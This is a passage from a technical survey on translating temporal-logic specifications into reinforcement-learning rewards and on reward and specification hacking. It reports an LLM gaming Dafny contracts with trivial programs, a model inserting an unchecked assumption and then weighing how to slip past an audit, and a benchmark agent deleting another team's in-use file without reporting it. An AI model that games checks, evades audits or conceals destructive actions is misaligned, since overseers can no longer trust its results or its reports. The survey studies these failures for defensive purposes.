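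This flaw affected the earliest scheme for learning from such objectives without a model of the environment, which Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2014. They used a Rabin automaton, which has pairs of good and bad sets of transitions. It accepts a trace if, for at least one pair, the good transitions occur infinitely often and the bad ones only finitely often. Each pair has its own reward function, with a bonus for good transitions and a penalty for bad ones. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, then so does every policy that maximizes the reward for at least one of the pairs, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

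Hahn and colleagues give two counterexamples. In one, an agent starts in a corner of a two-by-two grid and must settle permanently in one of the two neighbouring cells without ever entering the opposite corner. At each step it can rest or move, and a move takes it along its row with probability p and along its column otherwise. Moving once and then resting always succeeds. But the reward function for each pair rewards only one of the two cells, so an agent that lands in the other moves again to try to reach the rewarded cell, and may enter the forbidden corner. At p = 0.5, this lowers its chance of success from 1 to 2/3, whichever pair the designer chooses.

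The other counterexample has no bad transitions and only one pair, so choosing a different pair can't help. One action is certain to satisfy the formula and another is a gamble, but the agent prefers the gamble whenever p, the chance of the favourable outcome, is above one half.

Hahn and colleagues' repair uses a different automaton, which marks some transitions as accepting and none as rejecting, and makes at most one nondeterministic choice as it reads the trace. Each time the agent takes an accepting transition, the run ends with a reward of 1 with probability 1 − ζ, and otherwise continues with no reward. A policy that keeps taking accepting transitions forever will eventually receive the reward, however rarely they occur. If a policy takes only k of them, it receives the reward with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is close to zero if ζ is close enough to 1.

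They prove that above some threshold for ζ, every policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. But the threshold depends on the environment. Their argument shows that ζ is high enough if 1 − ζ times the expected number of accepting transitions before the agent settles into its final pattern is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. If that number is 20 and the gap is one percentage point, this condition requires ζ to exceed 0.9995. An engineer who doesn't know the environment won't know either number.

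A larger ζ also makes learning harder, because the agent has to take more accepting transitions before it gets any reward. A smaller ζ can hide the difference between good and bad policies. One of Hahn and colleagues' test environments has two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions all along it but ends in failure, while the second has none but ends in success. Any ζ between 0 and 1 works here in theory, because one policy is certain to succeed. But when ζ was close to 0, the learning algorithm rated both chains equally and mixed them, which succeeded half the time. When ζ was close enough to 1, it chose the chain that ends in success.

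### A translation that always keeps the optimum

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) reports an earlier proof that no translation into discounted rewards preserves the optimum in every environment unless it can use the transition probabilities. The paper shows that a translation into average rewards can do so without them, if a reward machine supplies the rewards. This translation uses only the states, the actions and the formula. Whatever the probabilities are, a policy that maximizes the average reward also maximizes the chance of satisfying the formula. The result covers all ω-regular objectives, which include everything LTL can express.

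The construction avoids the gambling problem by rewarding every step instead of every accepting transition. In the product, the program finds regions where an agent can stay forever while satisfying the formula, and fixes one action for each state in them. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that it follows these actions. If it deviates, it receives nothing from then on. A policy that settles into such a region therefore averages 1 per step, whether accepting transitions occur every step or every tenth step.

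Finding these regions requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the possible transitions aren't known in advance, the reward machine has to store every transition the agent has seen and recompute the regions whenever a new transition appears. This can make the reward machine exponentially large, whereas it is about the same size as the automaton when the possible transitions are known. A policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability, so the theorem is useful even if an engineer can't find an exactly optimal policy.

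The same formula can be used unchanged in different buildings, but this reward machine can't, because it refers to particular states and actions. An earlier result shows that no reward machine based only on labels, such as "petrol", can preserve the optimum in every environment. A program has to generate a new reward from the formula for each new set of states.

The paper also proves that an agent can learn an optimal policy "in the limit". In round k, the algorithm solves an ordinary discounted problem with discount factor 1 − 1/k and error tolerance 1/k. With probability 1, there is some round after which every policy it produces is optimal, but the algorithm doesn't indicate when it has reached that round. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) continues this work with reward machines that can make guesses, so that standard algorithms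 can learn such objectives without first estimating the transition probabilities.

### What an agent can learn in finite time

The standard guarantee about how much training is enough is called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). For any chosen ε and δ, a PAC algorithm returns a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, and the numbers of states and actions. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards.

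*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a trace satisfies the formula. "The light stays on for two steps" meets this condition, but neither half of the warehouse specification, F target ∧ G ¬obstacle, does.

Their explanation uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g with two actions and has to reach a state h. One action leads to h with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in g. The other leads to a dead end with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in g. The environments differ only in which action is which. Until the agent leaves g, it has no evidence about which environment it is in, so it can only guess which action is right. Repeating the right action eventually reaches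 h with certainty, while the wrong action never reaches it.

An algorithm needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples to reduce the chance of a wrong policy to δ. For δ = 0.1, this is about 160 samples if p is 0.01 and about 16,000 if p is 0.0001. Since p can be arbitrarily small and the engineer doesn't know it, no number of samples is enough for every environment.

An agent with discounted rewards has the same trouble telling the actions apart, but choosing the wrong one loses it very little reward. If reaching h gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9 and p is 0.0001, the right action is worth only about 0.0009, because the agent usually reaches h so late that discounting has removed almost all of the reward. Under the formula F h, the same mistake reduces the probability of success from 1 to 0. Discounted rewards are easier to learn partly because they give so little weight to the distant future,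 but engineers often write "always" or "eventually" to cover that future.

Yang and colleagues tested several existing algorithms, including Hahn and colleagues' method, on this pair of environments with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy kept growing as p shrank. The theorem doesn't rule out learning LTL objectives in practice. In Hahn and colleagues' own tests, the learned policies reached the best possible satisfaction probability on all 21 benchmark models. But a model checker confirmed those results using full access to each environment, which an engineer with an unknown environment doesn't have.

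An engineer can recover a guarantee in several ways, each with a drawback. She can write deadlines into the formula, so that a bounded number of steps is enough to tell whether it is satisfied. She can supply a lower limit on the environment's transition probabilities, if she knows one. Or she can accept an algorithm that bounds how far its policy might be from optimal, although that bound can be as large as 1, which is uninformative.

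Littman and colleagues instead change the meaning of the operators. In geometric LTL, their variant, each operator has a constant chance of expiring at every step. "Always stay in a good state" becomes "stay in a good state until the operator expires". Suppose the operator expires with probability 0.1 per step, and a policy leaves the good state with probability 0.001 per step. The policy satisfies the ordinary LTL formula with probability 0, because it is certain to leave eventually, but it satisfies the geometric version with probability about 0.99. Small errors in estimating the environment therefore have small effects, so an agent can learn the objective in finite time. However, the engineer has to choose the expiry rate, which works much like a discount factor, and the agent may learn a policy that is certain to violate the original formula.

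### How strongly a formula is satisfied

Even where the optimum survives the translation, the reward can be as sparse as one that pays the boat only for finished laps. One remedy is to score how strongly a run satisfies the formula. This score, called robustness, follows a few rules:

- For a comparison such as distance < 0.2, it is the margin, 0.2 − distance.
- For *not*, it is the score with its sign reversed.
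- For *and*, it is the lower of the two scores. For *or*, it is the higher.
- For *always*, it is the lowest score at any step. For *eventually*, it is the highest.

A positive score means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means it violates it. Suppose a robot has to come within 0.2 metres of its target and never touch a shelf. If it gets to 0.05 metres from the target and stays at least 0.1 metres from the shelves, the two parts score 0.15 and 0.1, and the run gets the lower score, 0.1. If it had come no closer to the target than 0.5 metres, the run would have scored −0.3, and getting slightly closer would have improved the score.

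Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, trained a simulated arm with three joints to maximize expected robustness. The arm had to reach a goal past two obstacles, or visit three goals in a fixed order past three obstacles. Training on robustness gave the best results on both tasks, though a well-tuned reward based on distances did about as well on the single goal. On the ordered goals, robustness was well ahead, and an agent trained with fixed rewards for goals and fixed penalties for collisions learned nothing useful. But Li and colleagues compared the policies by their robustness scores, which favours the agent that trained on robustness.

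A test on a real Baxter robot avoids this problem because it measured whether the bread went into the toaster. The robot had to put a slice of bread into the slot without hitting the toaster or the table, and let go only once the bread was in. The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten trials, while a policy trained on a hand-written reward never learned when to open the gripper. That reward had three weights, for distance to the slot, distance from the toaster and gripper position. The researchers tuned them by hand because an exhaustive search on a physical robot wasn't feasible. Ten trials against a single alternative are weak evidence.

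Robustness needs some tuning too. In Li and colleagues' formula, the gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, while other parts concerned distances in space. Joining parts with *and* gives the whole the lowest of their scores, so the units affect which part the agent works on. Li and colleagues rescaled the gripper scores by hand so that all parts counted equally, which amounts to choosing weights.

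### Strong on average, but less often successful

A single run with positive robustness satisfies the formula, so it is tempting to conclude that a policy with higher expected robustness is more likely to satisfy it. This doesn't follow if outcomes are random. Compare two policies for the same formula:

| Policy | Success | Failure | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 60% of runs, scoring +10 | 40% of runs, scoring −1 | 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 |
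| Careful | 95% of runs, scoring +1 | 5% of runs, scoring −1 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 |

An agent that maximizes expected robustness chooses the bold policy, which fails eight times as often. All successes count equally under the formula, but wider margins raise expected robustness, so a few successes with very wide margins can outweigh many failures. Maximizing expected robustness therefore introduces a trade-off between margin and reliability that the engineer did not specify in the formula.

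Capping the score at +1 would fix this example, because the bold policy would then average 0.2. But differences in how badly policies fail can still distort the average. Scoring every success +1 and every failure −1 makes maximizing the average the same as maximizing the probability of success, but near misses then score no better than complete failures, so the learning signal is sparse again.

### Denser signals from formulas

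Recent methods try to give the agent more frequent feedback without changing what it should learn. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) starts with a sparse reward from earlier work. Each visit to an accepting state gives a reward of 1 − β and multiplies all later rewards by β. Every other step gives no reward and multiplies later rewards by γ, which is much closer to 1. A run that visits accepting states infinitely often has a return of nearly (1 − β)(1 + β + β² + …) = 1, almost regardless of how far apart the visits are. As γ approaches 1, a policy's expected return approaches its probability of satisfying the formula. This preserves the optimum in the limit, much like Hahn and colleagues' ζ.

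To make this reward denser, Bozkurt and colleagues replace true and false with probabilities. If a robot has to stay below a speed limit, the label "below the limit" has a probability of one half at the limit, and the probability rises as the robot slows down. The automaton is then in a mixture of states, and the agent can use a simulator that computes derivatives to find how a small change in each action would change the reward. They report much higher rewards and much shorter training times than with the sparse version.

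But the limit theorem concerns the sparse reward and doesn't automatically carry over to the softened one. The softened reward gives a robot just over the limit almost as much credit as one just under it, so it can rank two policies differently from the formula. The formula may itself omit part of the intent, so a faithful translation can at most prevent a mismatch between the formula and the reward. The paper overstates this when it says that writing requirements in LTL inherently prevents a mismatch between intended and learned behaviour.

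Adalat and Belardinelli reward the agent at every step according to how true the formula is so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a cart balancing a pole, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as it reaches the maximum angle. In 11 of 12 test environments, agents completed more of the task with these graded rewards than with true-or-false ones. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, completion rose from about 5% to 95%. But the graded rewards beat the environments' own hand-written reward functions in only three of the 12, and in one of those by just 0.1 percentage points.

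The correctness theorem guarantees that the reward equals the formula's degree of truth, but not that the agent will find the policy most likely to make the formula fully true. The average degree of truth can mislead in the same way as average robustness. The engineer also still chooses weights, such as the 4 for staying balanced and the 2 for reaching the goal position in the cart's specification.

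An older technique, potential-based shaping, adds bonus rewards that can speed up learning and provably leave the optimal policy unchanged. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ, such as a measure of progress towards the goal, and each move from s to s′ earns a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, because every later potential is added once and subtracted once. This total is the same for every policy, so the bonuses don't affect which policy is best.

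If the bonuses in the boat race came from a potential function, a boat that shuttled back and forth on one tile would lose on the way back what it gained on the way out. Its bonuses would have the same total value as those of a boat that sails laps.

Shaping preserves the optimum of whatever reward it is added to, so it can't correct a translation that is already wrong. How much it helps also depends on how informative the potentials are. Adalat and Belardinelli note that a program can compute potentials from a reward machine, but that these reflect only progress through the machine. The car from the petrol-station example would get a bonus for moving from "not yet" to "once", but on a larger map it would get nothing for driving closer to the station.

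## Do learning agents exploit formal specifications as they exploit rewards?

Even if an engineer translates a formula into a reward without any loss, the agent learns the policy most likely to satisfy the formula, which may not match what she wanted. Theorists have worked out when a mismatch between a reward and the designer's goal can do harm, and most of their argument also applies to formulas.

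### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy, which is the reward the designer writes, with a true reward that captures the intent. They call the pair *hackable* if some two policies π and π′ satisfy

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected return. In other words, moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no two policies do this, the pair is *unhackable*, and raising the proxy's return can never lower the true one.

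Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. This proxy omits the kitchen, but the kitchen is worth no more to the owner than either room it counts.

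This stops working once the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that cleans only the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. They score 1 and 0.9 under the proxy but 1 and 1.9 under the owner's values, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any finite Markov decision process, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Any proxy that usefully simplifies the true reward is therefore hackable.

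The reason is that expected return is linear in visit counts. A policy's visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and its return is

J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a).

We can treat a policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point. Each reward function then has a fixed direction in which its return rises fastest. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. That step is always available to a policy that takes every action with nonzero probability, because such a policy can move in every direction.

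The theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose proxy scores are within any fixed distance of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets leave room for small changes to a policy. It doesn't hold for a finite set of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists as long as the policies don't all have the same visit counts.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that this definition may be too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of just one pair of policies, even if no training run would ever produce those two policies. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change, although a policy that did so would score badly on dishes and well on human values. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee against hacking, but it doesn't predict that a given agent will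 go wrong.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that is closer to how designers work. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states the base policy visits and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

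In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, the true objective is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when cars drive as people usually do. When they trained the simulator's autonomous cars to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy. Their definition also suggests penalising the agent for straying from the states and actions that the base policy visits. They prove that a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

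### The same argument for formulas

A courier robot has 50 steps to deliver a parcel. The engineer writes "deliver the parcel", but she also wants the robot to avoid crossing the flower bed. The short route crosses the bed, and the long route sometimes takes more than 50 steps.

| Policy | Probability of satisfying the proxy | Probability of satisfying the intent |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (long route) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
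| Careless (short route) | 0.99 | 0 |
| Stays at the depot | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the chance of satisfying the written formula takes the short route. It would do the same if the engineer had offered one point per delivery, so writing the objective in logic doesn't help her here. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition helps explain why she might not notice the gap between the proxy and her intent. If she had only watched human couriers, who walk round flower beds, every delivery she saw would have satisfied both.

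Skalse and colleagues prove their theorem for Markov rewards. Extending it to formulas is an inference from their argument, and it requires some conditions. Suppose a fixed number of steps, H, is enough to settle whether a trace satisfies each formula. We can then combine the environment with a step counter and two automata, one for the proxy and one for the intent. Each formula gets its own reward function, which gives 1 at step H if that formula's automaton accepts and 0 otherwise. The expected return is then the probability of satisfying the formula, multiplied by a discount factor that is the same for every policy and so doesn't affect how policies rank.

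The theorem applies if that environment is finite and the agent can randomise and base its actions on the automata and the counter. Two formulas are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if the agent's behaviour doesn't affect the probability of satisfying one of them. For example, "Deliver the parcel" is a safe proxy on a map without flower beds, because there it is equivalent to the intended goal.

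This construction doesn't cover formulas without a deadline, because there is no fixed step by which they are always decided. A simpler argument covers them if the agent can toss a weighted coin before it sets out and follow one of two policies for the whole run. Its probability of satisfying any formula is then the weighted average of the two policies' probabilities. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with the proxy's probability on the horizontal axis and the intent's on the vertical. The three couriers form a triangle, and coin tosses fill in its interior. Any filled-in area contains two points where one is further right but lower than the other, and those two policies make the proxy and intent a hackable pair. The pair is unhackable only if all the points lie on one straight line that doesn't slope downwards.

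### What a stronger formula guarantees

Formulas do have one advantage over rewards, because one formula can imply another. Suppose every trace that satisfies the written formula φ also satisfies the intent ψ. If every run of the system satisfies φ, then every run also satisfies ψ. This holds however hard the agent searches for loopholes in φ, because any loophole it finds is still a way of satisfying ψ.

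This also fits the theorem, because every policy certain to satisfy φ fulfils the intent with probability 1, so switching between such policies cannot lower that probability. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, preventing reward hacking requires limiting the set of possible policies or the optimisation. A synthesis tool that accepts only strategies certain to win imposes such a limit.

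The engineer can still benefit from writing a specification that is stricter than her intent, such as "deliver the parcel and stay on the paved path". She then needs to know only that no flowers grow on the path, and she doesn't have to list the flower beds, the vegetable patch and the neighbour's sleeping dog. The drawbacks are that the robot can't satisfy the specification if a van blocks the path, and that the specification forbids a harmless step onto the lawn to let a child pass.

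Proving that a robot satisfies a formula guarantees what the engineer intended only if the formula implies her intent. The usual mistake is to forget a requirement, which leaves a clause out of a conjunction and makes the formula weaker. "Deliver the parcel" follows from her intent but doesn't imply it, so a proof that the robot always delivers shows nothing about the flowers. The proof therefore gives no guarantee in the case that causes the most trouble, where nobody thought of the flower bed.

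It also weakens when satisfaction is only probable, as it usually is for a learned policy. A policy that satisfies the stronger formula with probability p satisfies the intent with probability at least p. That is a useful floor, but the ranking of policies above it can go wrong again. Consider two robots that always deliver on time:

| Robot | Stays on the path | Steps harmlessly onto the lawn | Tramples the bed |
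|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 19% | 1% |

Robot A satisfies the strict formula with probability 0.90, and robot B with probability 0.80. But B satisfies the intent with probability 0.99, compared with 0.90 for A. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the strict formula would therefore choose A, which ruins ten times as many flower beds as B.

The floor also constrains little about the remaining runs. At 99%, a robot that makes 1,000 deliveries will break the formula about ten times on average, and the formula doesn't limit how badly. The probability comes from a model of the garden or a sample of trial runs, so the floor is only as reliable as that model or sample.

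### Full marks under a weak contract

Verified programming looks like a favourable case for formal specifications, because the guarantee covers every input instead of a percentage of runs. In the programming language Dafny, a method can have a contract, with preconditions that state which inputs it must handle and postconditions that state what must be true of the result. A verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract for all permitted inputs.

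In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write Dafny code, using the verifier's result as the reward. The reward was 1 if a program compiled and verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It was also 0 if the program changed the contract or used commands that switch verification off, so the model couldn't gain from the most obvious kinds of cheating.

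On 265 held-out problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Since a program that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1, between 53% and 58% of the programs must have passed verification at that peak. But Tan read a sample of the outputs and found that many of the verified programs had little to do with the tasks, a problem Tan calls *specification hacking*.

One problem was about packing cowbells, but its contract included nothing about packing, and its only postcondition was that the result be at least 0. The model's program returned 0 for every input, and the verifier correctly accepted it.

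In another problem, the model had to compute the remaining area of a farm. The contract required the result to equal the output of a helper function, and the file included that function with its formula, a × b − a − b + 1. The model just called the helper. Tan treats this as the same kind of failure as an incorrect program that always returns 0, but the farm program gives the right area. Calling the helper taught the model nothing about writing algorithms, so this hack defeats the purpose of the training exercise more than the purpose of the program.

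Tan examined the model's answers to five validation problems at each checkpoint to diagnose how it earned its reward, so the thesis doesn't establish how common either pattern was. The answers grew short early in training and then settled into nearly fixed templates, which suggests that training reinforced the shortcuts.

The filtering that followed gives a rough idea of the contracts' quality. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score each task in a larger Dafny collection from 0 to 3 for difficulty, for how faithfully the contract matched the description in words, and for how much of the solution the contract leaked. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty, and tolerated some leakage. This left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, including 196 of the 677 derived from APPS, the set of programming problems behind the first experiment. Some tasks were rejected only because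 they were too easy, so these figures don't measure how many contracts were faulty.

Training on the filtered tasks was much harder. The held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. A later experiment, with a larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and try again, raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%. These results are probably closer to real skill than the original 58%, but the tasks, output format and (in the last case) the model all changed, so subtracting one result from another doesn't give the share of hacks. The filter also depends on a language model's interpretation of what each contract was supposed to mean, so a weak contract can remain if the model misreads the description.

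### Why a rising reward does not settle the matter

Tan found the problem by reading programs. The reward rose as one would hope, so it did not reveal the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows why the reward alone is uninformative. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from automatic checks such as tests or proofs. The paper studies a check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. A weak contract is such a check, since a program that packs the cowbells properly also returns a number that is at least 0, so it passes.

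Let p be the share of answers the check accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 0.50 to 0.60 during training while q rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The reward has gone up by a fifth, but correct answers have fallen from 40% to 36%. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training exactly when, at some moment,

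p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained as the check accepts more answers.

Moya and colleagues also prove that a monitor can't detect the shift from the training record, however complete, if the check is its only information about correctness. The record would look the same if every accepted answer were right. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on that record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking the right ones. The result doesn't apply to a person who reads the cowbell program, because she knows what the task was about, which the verifier doesn't. The remedy Moya and colleagues propose also uses information the verifier lacks. They obtain the true verdict for some accepted answers and adjust the training accordingly.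 In their language-model experiment, this reversed a trend in which reward was rising and correctness falling.

A weak check does not necessarily lead to worsening behaviour. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models on short Python tasks in two versions of an experiment. One version rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task. The other used a separate set of about a hundred tests per task.

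In the main model's runs with the original tests, Zhang found 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set. He judged about 48% of them to be actually wrong, while the rest failed because of quirks in the tests. But the rate of such programs stayed flat during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. On new tasks, the model trained with the larger set finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead of the one trained with the original tests. The weak tests inflated the reward by about 8 points but did not measurably harm the model's ability.

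In Zhang's interpretation, training selected errors the model was already making and didn't teach it to look for gaps. That may depend on scale, since the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps. The study also provides a precaution that takes little compute. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Tests aren't formal contracts, but an engineer could similarly sample programs for each contract and inspect those the verifier accepts.

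### An audit that outranks the verifier

A model can also earn a verified result dishonestly, by changing the contract or by telling the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, built a reward to make both unprofitable. Their agent has up to 20 turns in which to write code, run it, call the verifier and submit. Every submission goes through an audit with two parts:

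- A specification check extracts the contract from the submitted program and compares it, clause by clause, with the original. Any weakened, added or missing clause fails.
- A proof check searches for commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, such as unchecked assumptions.

The verifier breaks each task into proof obligations, and a submission earns partial credit for the share it proves. Ma and colleagues fix the list of obligations before the agent starts, so it can't collect credit by inventing trivial ones. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2, and audit failures carry penalties large enough to produce this order:

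| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, original contract | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered contract | −1 to 0 |
| No submission at all | −1.5 |
| Unproved assumption | −2 or less |

An agent that can't finish a proof does better to hand in an honest fragment than to cheat.

Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the size of the model. Some of these failures may have been accidental, since the agent had to return the contract along with its code. After training, the largest model (35 billion parameters) had a failure rate of nearly zero on the Dafny tasks and 0.4% when it wrote code for SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on repairs to real Python projects. The share of new code-writing tasks for which it produced a complete proof without cheating rose from 66.1% to 93.5% in Dafny and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof. With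 an all-or-nothing reward that also gave no credit for unsound proofs, the Dafny figure reached only 71.0%, so much of the gain came from partial credit.

One of their logged episodes resembles the impossible coding tasks of ImpossibleBench. The contract required something that doesn't exist. The model recognized this and filled the gap with an unchecked assumption, after which the verifier reported every obligation as proved. The solution would have received full marks, but the audit penalized it. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check.

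The audit might have missed some exploits, because its proof check is weaker than its specification check. The specification check compares against the original contract, but the proof check only looks for commands on a list of forbidden ones for each language, so it misses any command left off the list.

The audit also does not check whether the contract itself is adequate. A program that returned 0 for the cowbell problem would leave the contract intact, add no assumptions and earn the maximum score. Ma and colleagues' audit and Tan's filter therefore solve different problems, and a training pipeline needs something like both.

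An agent can complete a valid proof and still fail to repair the software. Each SWE-Proof task includes a formal model of the behaviour that a repair should produce, and the proofs concern this model, not the project's own code. When Ma and colleagues asked the agent to repair the project as well, its best rate of complete proofs was 88.1%, but its best rate of repairs that passed the project's hidden tests was 72.5%. Many of the failed repairs must therefore have come with a valid proof. Learning to do both together did help, at least in the version where a second model assisted with the proofs, since the repair rate before training was 59.6%.

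### Weak contracts, loopholes and bugs

All of these cases can produce the message "verified" for a program nobody wanted, but they call for different repairs.

| Fault | What happened in the proof | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Weak contract | The proof is valid, but the contract omits part of the task | The contract |
| Altered contract | The proof is valid for a different contract | The rules for submissions |
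| Unchecked assumption | The verifier accepted a claim without proof, as the language allows | The rules for submissions |
| Bug in the verifier | The verifier accepted a false proof | The verifier |

In Tan's two examples and the episode with the impossible contract, the verifier behaved as its documentation would lead one to expect, so none of these cases involved a bug. Better verification software would not have caught the cowbell program, because the program does meet its contract.

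A bug in the verifier is more damaging to the argument from stronger formulas. That argument requires the system to satisfy φ, but a faulty verifier can report that it does when it doesn't. Making φ stricter doesn't prevent this. An agent trained on the verifier's output would be rewarded for triggering the bug, just as game-playing agents in reinforcement learning are rewarded for exploiting glitches in their simulators. Engineers look for such bugs by fuzzing, which means running a verifier on many generated programs.

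### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Most AI agents work from plain-language instructions, without a formal contract. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often these agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and testers repeated each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

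OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models, and its GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1%. Gray Swan reports rates of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

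GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and the 0.4% of audit failures on SWE-Proof aren't comparable, so they don't show that plain instructions work as well as formal contracts. Ma and colleagues counted submissions that altered a contract or assumed a proof, from a model they had just trained not to do either, and they didn't count programs that exploited a weak contract. Gray Swan counted whole runs and used a much wider definition of cheating. Its figures do show that cheating rates can differ by a factor of nearly 80 between models given the same tasks, so the form of the objective can't be the only thing that determines how often an agent cheats.

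In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The goal would be easy to write as the formula F space_free, and the run satisfies it. To rule out the run, an engineer would have had to foresee that another team might be using the file and add G ¬delete_in_use.

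## What tools find a mistake in a specification or a reward function?

A synthesis tool would report that F space_free is realizable, because an agent can free space by deleting another team's file. Counterstrategies and unrealizable cores only help with impossible goals, so the engineer needs another way to notice a goal that is achievable but wrong.

In *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, Ehlers and Raman (2014) explain why mistakes in a specification are harder to find in synthesis than in verification. In verification, people build the system and write the specification separately. When the system violates the specification, an engineer examines the offending trace and decides which of the two is wrong, so she also finds errors in the specification. In synthesis, the system is generated from the specification and always satisfies it, so she has no such trace to examine.

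### Checks that need only the specification

Ehlers and Raman added a set of automatic checks to the synthesis tool slugs. The engineer compares each result with what she expected, and a mismatch suggests an error.

The simplest check removes one assumption at a time and tests whether the specification is still realizable. In one example, a robot has to keep visiting two corners of a workspace with two doors, and the specification assumes that each door is open infinitely often. The specification is realizable without either assumption. A finer check tests whether an assumption lets the robot succeed from more positions or reach a goal with less waiting. The assumption about the bottom door helps with both corners. The assumption about the top door makes no difference in any controller the tool would build, so either the engineer forgot a requirement that involves that door or the door is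 useless.

Another check finds specifications like the one for the maze, where the robot could succeed by making an assumption false. It adds the guarantee G F false, which no system can keep. If the system can still satisfy the specification from some position, it must be able to make an assumption false from there. Ehlers and Raman try this on two robots that share a workspace. The specification assumes that when the robots are next to each other and the first stays put, the second eventually moves. The check finds positions where the first robot can make this assumption false by trapping the second. They relax the assumption so that it doesn't require a move in the top row, and the check then finds no such positions.

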